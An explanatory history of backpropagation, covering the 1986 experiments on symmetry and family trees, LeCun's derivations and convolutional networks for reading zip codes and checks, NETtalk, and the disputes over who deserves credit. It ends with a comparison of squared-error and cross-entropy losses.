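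In nearly all these experiments the training set contained every possible pattern, so they could show that a network had found a solution but not that it could handle new patterns. The sequence task did test this. A recurrent network, trained by unrolling it in time as Werbos had done, received two letters, one after the other, and had to produce four digits. The first letter determined the first two digits and the second letter the other two. After training on 20 of the 25 letter pairs, the network completed four of the remaining five correctly. On the fifth, it produced an output of 0.48 when it needed more than 0.5. Another run, starting from different random weights, got all five right.

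Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge, since in practice the procedure led to a solution in virtually every case. They had no convergence theorem, and they didn't address how learning time grows with the size of the problem, which Minsky and Papert thought was the more important question. The report mentions parity problems with up to eight inputs but gives the number of sweeps only for the four-input problem.

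### Why weights of 1, 2 and 4 detect symmetry

The *Nature* paper reports two tasks. The first, symmetry, is carried over from the 1985 report. The network receives six inputs, each on or off, and must decide whether the right half mirrors the left. A single unit can't do this, because when the four inner inputs are off, the task is to tell whether the first and last inputs agree, which is the complement of XOR.

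Rumelhart and colleagues used two hidden units and changed the weights once per sweep. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 patterns, the first hidden unit had these weights, from the first input to the last:

$$14.2,\quad -3.6,\quad 7.2,\quad -7.2,\quad 3.6,\quad -14.2.$$

Inputs in mirror positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. In a symmetric pattern, both members of each pair are on or both are off, so their contributions sum to zero. Because the hidden unit has a negative bias, it stays off.

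But other patterns must not add up to zero by accident, and this is where the ratio matters. In units of 3.6, the weights on the left half are close to 4, −1 and 2. Each possible left half then contributes a different amount:

| Left half | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The right half contributes the number for its mirror image, with the sign reversed. Because all eight numbers are different, the total is zero only if the two halves match. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would fail, since 1 and 2 on one side would balance 3 on the other. The ratio 1:2:4 works because, as with binary numbers, no two combinations of 1, 2 and 4 have the same sum, even if one of the three is made negative.

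If the halves don't match, the total is at least 3.6 above or below zero. A positive total turns on the first hidden unit. A negative total pushes that unit further off but turns on the second, which has the same weights with all the signs reversed. Either hidden unit alone can turn off the output unit, which has a bias of 6.4 and receives −8.8 from a hidden unit that is fully on. The sum is −2.4, which gives an output of about 0.08.

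Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in their 1985 report that this solution was more elegant than anything they had thought of, and that two hidden units were enough for every input length they tried. However, each additional pair of inputs needs a weight twice as large as the last, so with 20 inputs some weights must be 512 times as large as others.

### Two families

The second task was new, and it resembles recalling facts more than doing arithmetic. It used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife and nephew, give 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network receives the first person and the relationship, and has to output the second person. When there are two right answers, as with Colin's aunts, it has to output both.

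The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. Hinton explains in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) that he deliberately made any two people equally different at the input, just as the spelling of a word gives little idea of its meaning, so that any similarity between them had to be learned. The person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person.

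The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps and then got the other four right. To see how, the researchers looked at the weights from the 24 people to the first group of six hidden units:

- Unit 1 separated the English people from the Italians.
- Unit 2 encoded which generation a person belonged to.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family the person came from.

The input included none of these features, such as Colin being English or belonging to the youngest generation. The network had only facts about who was related to whom, and the features are useful for predicting those facts. For example, an uncle is normally one generation above his nephew. Hinton calls such a regularity a micro-inference, because it lets the network derive a feature of the answer from features of the question. A single unit that encodes a micro-inference helps with many facts, which is more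 efficient than storing each fact separately.

This also explains the four correct answers. Most of the six units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had nearly the same representation, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. If each person had been given a random code instead, the codes of people in similar positions would have had nothing in common, and there would have been no reason to expect correct new answers.

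The features were easy to interpret partly because of weight decay, which Hinton had also used on his Boltzmann machines. After each change, the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2%. A weight then stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up, so its final size shows how much it helps to reduce the loss. Without such measures, hidden units can be much harder to interpret. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams warned in their 1985 report that in most networks, especially those with more hidden units than they need, the meaning lies in the pattern of activity across many units, not in any one of them.

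### Representations as the main claim

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe their contribution differently in the two publications. In the abstract of the 1985 report, they call the procedure for finding the gradient their major theoretical contribution. In the abstract of the *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, they say that "the ability to create useful new features" distinguishes the method from earlier ones such as the perceptron rule. They work out the derivatives in about a page, as a means to this end.

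The change of emphasis made the claim stronger, because the method of computing the derivatives wasn't new. Control engineers and Werbos already had it, though Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams didn't know that, and the chain rule was centuries old. A perceptron could only learn weights for features that were chosen by hand or set at random. The *Nature* paper doesn't count the units in a perceptron's middle layer as true hidden units, because their input connections are fixed. The family-tree network learned its features through the same process that reduced its loss. Hinton told Mitchell, "we didn't invent it", but said they had shown that backpropagation really worked for learning representations. One of the paper's referees later told him that the family-tree example had been the deciding factor.

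In the paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams are more cautious than Parker was about relating the procedure to the brain. They write that in its current form it is not a plausible model of how brains learn, and suggest looking for more plausible ways to do gradient descent.

As evidence of generalisation, the family-tree result is encouraging but thin. Four right answers out of four are hard to explain by lucky guessing among 24 people. But a network that got only half of all new facts right would still pass this test one time in 16. (Hinton remembered the numbers a little differently in the interview with Mitchell, as 104 training examples and eight test examples.)

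The networks were tiny even for the time. Counting biases, the family-tree network had about 630 adjustable numbers, and the symmetry network had 17. But training took about 91,000 pattern presentations for the symmetry network and 150,000 for the family-tree network, so Minsky's complaint about 100,000 repetitions was fair if he meant single presentations. Still, at roughly 6 operations per weight for each presentation, the whole family-tree run took only slightly more than half a billion operations. Large computers could perform 100,000 operations per second by the mid-1960s, and at that speed the run would have finished in under two hours. Finding settings that worked would have taken many runs, but Papert seems to have been right that the experiments didn't have to wait for the computers of the 1980s.

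## How did Yann LeCun reach the method, and what did he build with it?

Yann LeCun was a doctoral student in Paris when he developed his own method for training hidden units. He presented it in French in June 1985, three months before Rumelhart's report, and in English in 1986. His method passed desired states, rather than derivatives, down through the network. In 1988 he published a derivation of backpropagation itself, using the mathematics of optimal control. He joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey the same year, and over the next decade he and his colleagues built networks that read the digits on envelopes and bank checks.

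### Virtual targets

LeCun's first networks were made of threshold units. He called these networks asymmetric because their connections, unlike those of a Boltzmann machine, don't need to have the same weight in both directions. In the 1986 paper he noted the usual obstacle, that a real task doesn't specify the states of the hidden units.

LeCun invented a target for each hidden unit and trained the unit as if the target had come with the data. Rosenblatt had done this too, but he chose the targets partly at random, whereas LeCun computed them from the layer above. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues call them "virtual targets" in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998).

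The simplest way to compute such a target is a weighted vote. Suppose all units output +1 or −1, and the units $k$ above hidden unit $j$ have targets $t_k$. The vote is on the left, and the recursion from backpropagation is on the right:

$$t_j = \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_k w_{kj}\,t_k\Bigr), \qquad \delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k.$$

Both calculations start at the output and work back through the layers, using the forward weights in reverse. But a target doesn't show how much a change would help. Suppose a hidden unit is on and feeds two output units, with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. The first output should be +1 and already is, by a wide margin. The second should be −1 but is +1. The hidden unit's target is the sign of the weighted sum of the outputs' targets, $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so it is +1, and the unit keeps pushing the second output toward +1. In a similar network of smooth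 units, the first output's error signal would be close to zero, and the second's would push the hidden unit down.

With smooth units, there is a choice of target that makes the two methods agree. Place each target a small step $\varepsilon$ from the unit's present output, in the direction that lowers the loss, and give the unit a loss of its own, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_j - t_j)^2$. Then

$$t_j = y_j - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad (y_j - t_j)\,f'(s_j)\,y_i = \varepsilon\,\delta_j\,y_i.$$

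The left side of the second equation is the derivative of the unit's own loss with respect to $w_{ji}$, treating the target as fixed. The right side is the derivative from backpropagation, multiplied by $\varepsilon$. A threshold unit's output can't change by a small amount, so LeCun's 1985 procedure was closely related to backpropagation but did not compute a gradient.

### Every layer as a constraint

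The 1988 derivation starts from a different view of the problem. The aim is to minimise the loss, but the units' outputs aren't free to take any value, because each has to obey $y_j = f(s_j)$. That makes training a minimisation under constraints, which Lagrange multipliers can handle, as they did in Parker's derivation. Give each unit a multiplier $\lambda_j$ and add its constraint to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = E + \sum_j \lambda_j\,\bigl(f(s_j) - y_j\bigr), \qquad s_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i.$$

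Whenever the constraints hold, every bracket is zero and $\mathcal{L}$ equals $E$, whatever the multipliers are. This leaves them free, and the useful choice is the one for which small changes in the outputs $y_j$ have no effect on $\mathcal{L}$. Each $y_j$ may appear in the loss, it appears in its own constraint, and it appears in the constraints of all the units $k$ that it feeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives

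$$\lambda_j = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j} + \sum_k w_{kj}\,f'(s_k)\,\lambda_k.$$

If we write $\delta_j$ for $f'(s_j)\,\lambda_j$, this becomes the recursion for error signals. Each multiplier $\lambda_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to unit $j$'s output, including that output's effect through all later layers.

The derivatives for the weights now take one line. Changing a weight changes the outputs of many later units, but with these multipliers those changes cancel out in $\mathcal{L}$. Only the place where the weight itself appears still counts:

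$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ji}} = \lambda_j\,f'(s_j)\,y_i = \delta_j\,y_i.$$

The derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the multipliers give the forward pass, those with respect to the outputs give the backward pass, and those with respect to the weights give the gradient.

A multiplier is the rate at which the loss changes when a constraint is violated. In the earlier worked example, with two sigmoid hidden units and an output of 0.561, the output unit's multiplier is $0.561 - 1 = -0.439$. The hidden units have multipliers of −0.108 and +0.108, and multiplying these by the slope of 0.235 gives the error signals found before, −0.0254 and +0.0254. If we added 0.01 to the first hidden unit's output, in violation of its equation, the loss would fall by about 0.0011.

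The Lagrangian derivation gives the same algorithm as the chain rule, which needs less machinery. LeCun (2004) teaches the chain rule version in *Gradient-Based Learning II*, a university lecture. One benefit of the Lagrangian version was its connection to control theory, where the multipliers are the adjoint. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, points out that this derivation is prominent in the optimal control textbook that Bryson and Ho published in the late 1960s. The connection let others bring tools from control to neural networks. Three decades after LeCun's early paper, *Deep learning as optimal control problems* (2019) used it as a main inspiration for studying whether training is stable and how to design stable networks.

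The other benefit was that the method could easily take in knowledge about the task. Suppose the weights are not independent but depend on a smaller set of parameters $u_q$. The constraints on the units look the same as before, so the forward and backward passes don't change. Only the last step does:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial u_q} = \sum_{j,i} \delta_j\,y_i\,\frac{\partial w_{ji}}{\partial u_q}.$$

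If several connections share one weight, the formula adds up their derivatives. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already done this to recognise a T or a C anywhere on a grid, and Werbos had done it for copies of a network at different times. LeCun's version also covers less obvious cases. In the symmetry network, for instance, a designer could require the first and last inputs to have opposite weights, $u$ and $-u$, and the derivative for $u$ would be the first connection's derivative minus the last one's. The 1988 paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*, applies the same reasoning to recurrent networks that settle into a steady state, according to nrschlies's summary of it.

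### Reading zip codes

At Bell Laboratories, LeCun's group used shared weights on a much larger problem than any in the 1985 report. The US Postal Service provided images of 9,298 handwritten digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its contractors had already located the zip codes and separated the digits, both hard tasks. The group scaled each digit to a 16 by 16 pixel greyscale image.

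In a fully connected network, every hidden unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. The network would have to learn to recognize a vertical stroke separately at each position in the image, and with so many weights it could fit the training digits but fail to recognize new ones. A convolutional network avoids both problems because each hidden unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the units in a group all use the same weights on different patches. Each group's outputs form a feature map, which shows where in the image a feature occurs.

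For example, suppose each unit looks at two neighbouring pixels in a single row, with weights of −1 and +1 and no activation function. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives the feature map 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which marks where the bright stretch begins and ends. If the bright stretch moves one pixel to the right, the feature map also shifts by one place, to 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. Two weights are therefore enough to detect these edges anywhere in the row.

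The exact position of a feature matters little for reading a digit, and it varies from writer to writer. In the networks that followed, LeCun's group therefore put an averaging layer after each convolutional layer. The averaging layer replaced each two-by-two block of units with a single unit, which made the feature map coarser and less sensitive to small shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron had alternated similar layers years before, but it learned without backpropagation. In LeCun's networks, backpropagation set all the weights, including those in the first few layers, which people had chosen by hand in an earlier digit reader from Bell Laboratories.

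LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, describe the first of these networks. It had about 64,000 connections but only 9,760 free weights. They trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on the other 2,007. After 23 passes through the training set, which took three days on a Sun workstation, it misread 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits. (A laptop from 2020 can do the same training in about a minute and a half.)

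Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) followed up later that year with *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, which reports a network with about a quarter as many free weights. They reached this design with Optimal Brain Damage, which removes the weights that matter least to the loss. The counts below are derived from their description, and the connections and free weights include biases. Their total of 4,635 units is higher than the table's because it also counts the 784 inputs and, apparently, one unit that supplies the biases.

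| Layer | Units | Connections | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 feature maps, from patches of 5 by 5 | 2,304 | 59,904 | 104 |
| Averaging | 576 | 2,880 | 8 |
| 12 feature maps, from patches of 5 by 5 | 768 | 32,768 | 512 |
| Averaging | 192 | 960 | 24 |
| Output, fully connected | 10 | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | 3,850 | 98,442 | 2,578 |

The first layer has 2,304 units but only 104 free weights, because the units share them. Connecting each unit separately to all 784 input pixels, which include a blank border around the digit, would take about 1.8 million weights. The output layer is the only one that doesn't share weights, and it contains three-quarters of the network's free weights.

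This time the group added printed digits, 2,549 for training and 700 for testing. The network made no errors on the printed test digits. Its error rate was 3.4% on the whole test set and about 4.6% on the handwritten digits alone, compared with the earlier 5.0%. The main result was that the smaller network could do without most of the weights. About half of its errors came from digits that the contractors had cut up badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data.

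A post office can send doubtful cases to a person, so a useful measure is how many digits the machine must reject to keep errors on the rest acceptably low. The network had to reject 9% of handwritten digits to bring the error rate on the rest down to 1%. This figure slightly overstates the network's performance, because the group used the test set to choose the rejection thresholds.

The zip-code networks also gave some evidence on how learning time grows with the size of the problem, a question the experiments of 1985 and 1986 had left open. Training the first one took about 168,000 presentations of digits. The family-tree network had needed 150,000 presentations, although it had only about a fifteenth as many adjustable numbers. Le Cun and colleagues write that the method scaled far better than small artificial problems had suggested, and they think this is because real data are redundant.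 In a single pass through a training set with hundreds of similar sevens, the network has many chances to learn what sevens look like, whereas XOR has only four patterns and the network must learn each one separately.

### LeNet-5 and its rivals

By 1998 the group had more data and faster computers, and had developed the design into LeNet-5, a network with seven layers, about 345,000 connections and 60,000 free weights. LeCun and colleagues compared it with a range of other methods on MNIST, a new collection of digits they had assembled from two sets published by the US standards agency NIST. NIST had intended the set written by Census Bureau employees for training and the set written by high-school students, which was much harder to read, for testing. The group mixed them so that both kinds of writer appeared in the 60,000 training images and the 10,000 test images, and made sure that no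 student's digits appeared in both.

Training LeNet-5 took 20 passes through the training set and two to three days on one processor. It misclassified 0.95% of the test digits. When the group added 540,000 shifted, stretched and slanted copies to the training set, the error rate fell to 0.8%, or 82 digits. People can't read some of those digits with confidence either.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
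| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (comparing with stored images) | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| Fully connected network, hidden layers of 300 and 100 | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1, an early convolutional network | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
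| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% |

Reading isolated digits stopped being a serious test long ago, and later networks make far fewer errors on MNIST. These results are still interesting as a comparison of methods that had the same data and were all in use at the time.

The clearest difference is between the convolutional and fully connected networks. LeNet-1, a convolutional network, had about 2,600 free weights and made roughly a third as many errors as the fully connected network with 300 hidden units, which had nearly 240,000. Both were trained with backpropagation, so the gap must come mostly from the convolutional design. Careful preparation of the images could reduce errors nearly as much. When the group straightened slanted digits first, the fully connected network's error rate fell from 4.7% to 1.6%.

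The case for LeNet-5 is weaker against the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes and needs no backpropagation. LeCun and colleagues write in their abstract that convolutional networks outperform all other techniques, but the best support vector machine equalled LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8%. Only the combination of three networks did better, by 0.1 percentage points, which is about the uncertainty they give for each figure. They acknowledge that the ordinary support vector machine's accuracy is remarkable, because it uses no knowledge of images and would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels in the same way every time. However, it needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, and the most accurate version needed twice as many, against roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. Another version needed less than twice as many multiplications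 as LeNet-5 and had an error rate of 1.1%.

### Reading bank checks

Speed mattered because the group wanted to sell the technology to banks. Their check reader found the amount written in numerals, cut it into possible characters, scored each one with LeNet-5, and picked the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount. LeNet-5 was the largest trainable part of this system, and the group could train several parts together on a single loss. They first trained the network on 500,000 character images to recognise 95 printable characters and reject scraps of ink that were not characters.

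Banks considered such a machine worth buying once it could read half of all checks with less than 1% errors and leave the rest to human operators. On 646 business checks with printed amounts, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% of the same checks correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. The 1% error rate is imprecise because it represents only six or seven checks, and the test didn't include handwritten amounts. But the drop in rejections is too large to be due to chance, and it cut the work left for human operators almost in half.

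NCR built the reader into its commercial check-processing machines, which banks across the United States used. The 1998 paper gives the volume as several million checks per day in its abstract but millions per month in its introduction.

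## Why did the 1986 version spread, and who deserves the credit?

Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group published methods for training hidden units within seven months in 1985, but only the publication by Rumelhart's group started a rush of interest. The mathematics can't be the reason, because Parker and Werbos had already published it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also had trained networks to show people, and a research group that had been looking for such a method.

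### A group with a book

The group called itself Parallel Distributed Processing, or PDP, and formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981. Olazaran-Rodriguez describes it as an alliance. Hinton had worked on neural networks through the 1970s, when few others did. Rumelhart, McClelland and Donald Norman were established psychologists who came from the dominant approach to AI, which used rules to manipulate symbols, but had grown dissatisfied with it. Members met with a few outsiders about once a year until 1984. One outsider, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, later called these meetings a "revolutionary cell". The 1985 report became a chapter in the group's two-volume 1986 book, which brought the derivation to psychologists and computer scientists who had no reason to read control theory.

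The revival was under way before the *Nature* paper appeared. A meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara drew 60 people in 1985. The next, at Snowbird, Utah, drew 160 in April 1986, six months before the paper came out, and had to turn applicants away. The 1985 report had been out for seven months by then, but much of the interest came from physicists following John Hopfield's work on networks that store patterns and recall them from incomplete versions. Widrow also attended, and had to introduce himself because nobody recognised him. Papert told Olazaran-Rodriguez that he didn't believe backpropagation was why the field took off.

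That goes too far, because most of the growth came afterwards. A conference in San Diego drew 1,500 people in June 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 a year later. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated from published papers that the field grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Large-scale funding came later still. In 1988 a DARPA manager told a conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb", and a study for the agency proposed spending $390 million over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months.

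Disappointment with rule-based AI probably helped more in later years than at the start. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999, and the loss of faith in older approaches made room for new ones.

### A network that learned to read aloud

One of the best-known early demonstrations was one that people could hear. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn spelling into speech sounds. This is hard in English, where "gave" has a long *a* and "have" a short one. The network receives seven letters at a time and has to give the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, for the letters, punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units that describe the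 sound by features such as the position of the tongue. The connections and one threshold per unit add up to 18,629 weights:

$$203 \times 80 + 80 \times 26 + (203 + 80 + 26) = 18{,}629.$$

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained this network on a transcript of a child's speech. They also trained networks with different numbers of hidden units on the 1,000 most common English words.

| Hidden units | Training text | Tested on | Correct sounds |
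|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 words of a child's speech | The same words | 95% |
| 80 | 1,024 words of a child's speech | The child's next 439 words | 78% |
| None | 1,000 common words | The same words | 82% |
| 120 | 1,000 common words | The same words | 98% |
| 120 | 1,000 common words | A dictionary of 20,012 words | 77% |
| 120 | The same, then the dictionary five times | The same dictionary | 90% |

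Hidden units cut the errors on the common words from 18% to 2%, which is good evidence that training these units was worthwhile on a real task. The results on new words are less impressive than they look, because the percentages count single sounds. If the network gets 78% of sounds right and its errors are independent, it gets a whole five-letter word right only 29% of the time. The 90% in the last row was measured after the network had trained on the whole dictionary, so it is not a result on new words.

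Sejnowski and Rosenberg fed the network's output into DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser, bypassing DECtalk's own pronunciation rules. Early in training the network used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it babbled. After ten training passes its speech was understandable. DECtalk with its own rules still performed better, and nobody turned NETtalk into a product. But Olazaran-Rodriguez reports that researchers were struck by how much less work NETtalk took, a summer compared with about 15 years for DECtalk. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk used, objected that the part NETtalk replaced had taken only three years.

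Two years later, a network trained with backpropagation did beat its hand-written rivals, when Gerald Tesauro's Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London. The field included five commercial programs and two others.

Affordable computers mattered more for these applications than for the tiny experiments of 1985 and 1986. NETtalk took a few days to train on a VAX minicomputer. Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that computing became ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the same run would have cost about 1,000 times as much in 1970, and few people would have paid that to test whether a network could learn pronunciation.

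### A participant's explanation and a historian's

LeCun and colleagues, who had taken part in these events, looked back in 1998 and listed three that made researchers accept gradient methods for complex tasks:

- Researchers noticed that local minima rarely caused serious trouble in practice, at first with early methods such as Boltzmann machines.
- Rumelhart and others popularised a simple and efficient way to compute the gradient in networks with several layers.
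- Experiments showed that the method could solve complicated tasks.

On this account, the method spread largely because people saw that it worked. Olazaran-Rodriguez, a sociologist of science, disagrees. He thinks that the scientific community had closed the argument about perceptrons in the late 1960s and that backpropagation was the "last push" that reopened it. But he denies that technical superiority can explain who wins such an argument, because superiority is what the argument is about. In his view, the winners are those who gather more allies, including machines and results as well as people. In a later article, under the shorter name Olazaran, he adds that the official history of the debate was rewritten after the revival.

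Olazaran-Rodriguez's best evidence is the response to Minsky and Papert when they repeated their criticism in 1988. They pointed out that the network for four-input parity had needed 45,200 presentations, and asked, "Is this a good result or a bad result?" Their book had helped to end interest in neural networks in 1969, but this time the criticism changed little. Olazaran-Rodriguez concludes that the same kind of argument can be decisive in one setting and not in another. A simpler explanation is that by 1988 researchers could point to NETtalk as evidence of a dependable method for training hidden units, which they had lacked in 1969.

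Werbos's failure fits the historian's account better, since he had a correct method and no allies. But he also had no striking example of a trained network, so we can't tell from his case whether he needed allies or an example more. The San Diego group had both, and the two were hard to separate because Sejnowski belonged to the group and its work gave him the method he used for NETtalk. LeCun's list gives good reasons why people kept using backpropagation once they had tried it. It doesn't explain as well why so many were willing to try it in 1986, and the group and its book must have made a large difference to that.

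### Schmidhuber and Hinton

As the method became central to AI, researchers publicly disputed its origins for years. In 2014 Schmidhuber argued that Linnainmaa deserved credit for it, and that the 1986 paper had only helped to popularise it. A year later LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a review of deep learning in *Nature*. Schmidhuber responded in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, objecting that the three had cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others, but not its inventors.

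The rule he proposed that year is reasonable. The inventor of a method gets credit for inventing it, the populariser gets credit for popularising it, and anyone who reinvents it has to say so after learning of the earlier work.

In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a long critique of the Honda Prize, a Japanese technology award that Hinton had received in 2019. He complained, among other things, that the prize's organisers credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," and called press reports crediting him with the invention "completely wrong". He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that the 1986 team had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting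 internal representations, which in his view made it popular.

In his Reddit post, Hinton conceded nearly everything Schmidhuber had said about who came first. They still disagree about what Hinton owed the earlier inventors once he knew of them. Readers won't find the correction in scientific papers, and Schmidhuber continued to object that Hinton's later surveys left out Linnainmaa.

LeCun disagrees with Schmidhuber about credit more generally. He told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber would give someone with "the germ of an idea" the credit for everything that came after it. Schmidhuber replied that science settles such disputes by the dates of publications and patents. LeCun's objection doesn't work against Linnainmaa's claim to the mathematics, since Linnainmaa's thesis contained the whole procedure. The objection is stronger on the question of who got neural networks to learn.

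### What the prizes were for

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In its announcement, the ACM credited Hinton with showing in 1986, with Rumelhart and Williams, that backpropagation lets networks discover their own internal representations. Hinton claimed much the same for himself a year later. The ACM also credited LeCun with an early version of the algorithm, although his work dates from 1985, years after the algorithm first appeared.

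The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Hinton for early work that made it possible for neural networks to learn. *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, describes Hinton's prize-winning contribution as a method that can find properties in data on its own. Demming (2024), in *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*, reports that this method is the Boltzmann machine. Hinton had once preferred it to backpropagation.

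Many people argued about who deserved credit for backpropagation. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, introduces Hinton as celebrated for popularising it. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, defends Werbos's priority, remarking that Newton's discoveries were still Newton's after Voltaire promoted them on the Continent.

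In March 2025, Bradford invited a machine learning mailing list to a discussion of the prize (*IAIFI Research Panel*, 2025). Schmidhuber replied to the list that it was a Nobel Prize for plagiarism, though he allowed that some of it may have been unintentional. His main charges concern other work, including his claim that Amari published the essentials of Hopfield's network ten years before Hopfield did. He had fewer objections about backpropagation. He wrote that the Nobel committee's background paper correctly cites Linnainmaa and Werbos, and he accepted that Rumelhart and colleagues had shown by experiment that the method can produce useful representations in hidden units. Hinton seems to have kept to his decision not to discuss the matter further.

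### Four kinds of credit

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, "inventor", for several achievements.

| Credit for | Strongest claim | Others with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics | Linnainmaa | Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, for step-by-step systems; possibly Ostrowski |
| Applying it to neural networks | Werbos | Rumelhart and Parker, independently; LeCun, with a closely related method |
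| Demonstrating what it could learn | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Sejnowski and Rosenberg; LeCun's group |
| Spreading it | The PDP group | The same researchers, through their applications |

Liu, in *Backstory of backpropagation*, similarly distinguishes priority (who came first) from paternity (whose work the later field descends from). He credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both. The last verdict is doubtful, because Werbos's work drew little attention until others had rediscovered the method.

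Werbos believed that his influence had spread by word of mouth. He told Olazaran-Rodriguez that in 1981 he had asked Charles Smith, the head of the centre where he worked, to let him apply the method to neural networks. He said that Smith refused, reviewed his conference paper on the subject, and then moved to a foundation that helped fund the PDP group's research. Rumelhart firmly denied any connection and said that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Werbos had no document showing a link, and Rumelhart, who started from the Widrow-Hoff rule, could plausibly have found the method without help.

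LeCun could himself claim credit for applying backpropagation to neural networks, but in 1988 he stressed the importance of the 1986 work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. He wrote of this application, "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." Rumelhart, who had found the algorithm for that team, died in 2011 and received neither prize.

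## What kinds of loss can be minimised this way?

Most of the backpropagation networks described so far minimised squared error, but the method can also be used with other losses. In his 1990 tutorial, Werbos describes backpropagation as a way to calculate the derivatives of any single target quantity, with squared error as a special case. The "one serious constraint" he names is that every step of the calculation must be a known, continuous and differentiable function.

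In practice the constraint is a little looser. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues require only that each step be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. For example, a step that outputs the smaller of two numbers has a slope of 1 for the smaller number and 0 for the larger. Its slope is undefined only when the two are equal, which almost never happens. Similarly, rectified units, which output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, have no definite slope only when the sum is zero.

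The word "continuous" matters here, because it rules out threshold units, which are also differentiable almost everywhere.

If a loss meets the requirement, gradient descent has a direction to follow, but the loss may still not get very low. Suppose the same input appears in the training data with a target of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The best possible output is 0.5, so no network can get the average of half the squared error for that input below 0.125.

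### Squared error and cross-entropy

The choice of loss also affects how fast a network learns. Suppose a sigmoid output unit gives $y = 0.01$ when the target $t$ is 1. This is nearly as wrong as it can be, so one would expect a large error signal. With half the squared error as the loss, the error signal is

$$\delta = (y - t)\,y(1 - y) = -0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = -0.0098.$$

The signal is tiny because it is multiplied by $y(1-y)$, the slope of the sigmoid. When a unit's output is near 0 but should be 1, or the reverse, the curve is almost flat, so changing the unit's summed input hardly changes its output.

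Cross-entropy treats the output as a probability and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer:

$$E = -t\ln y - (1 - t)\ln(1 - y), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = \frac{y - t}{y(1 - y)}.$$

Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid cancels the denominator and leaves $\delta = y - t$, which is −0.99. This is about 100 times as large as the signal from squared error.

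| Output when the target is 1 | Error signal, squared error | Error signal, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.081 | −0.9 |
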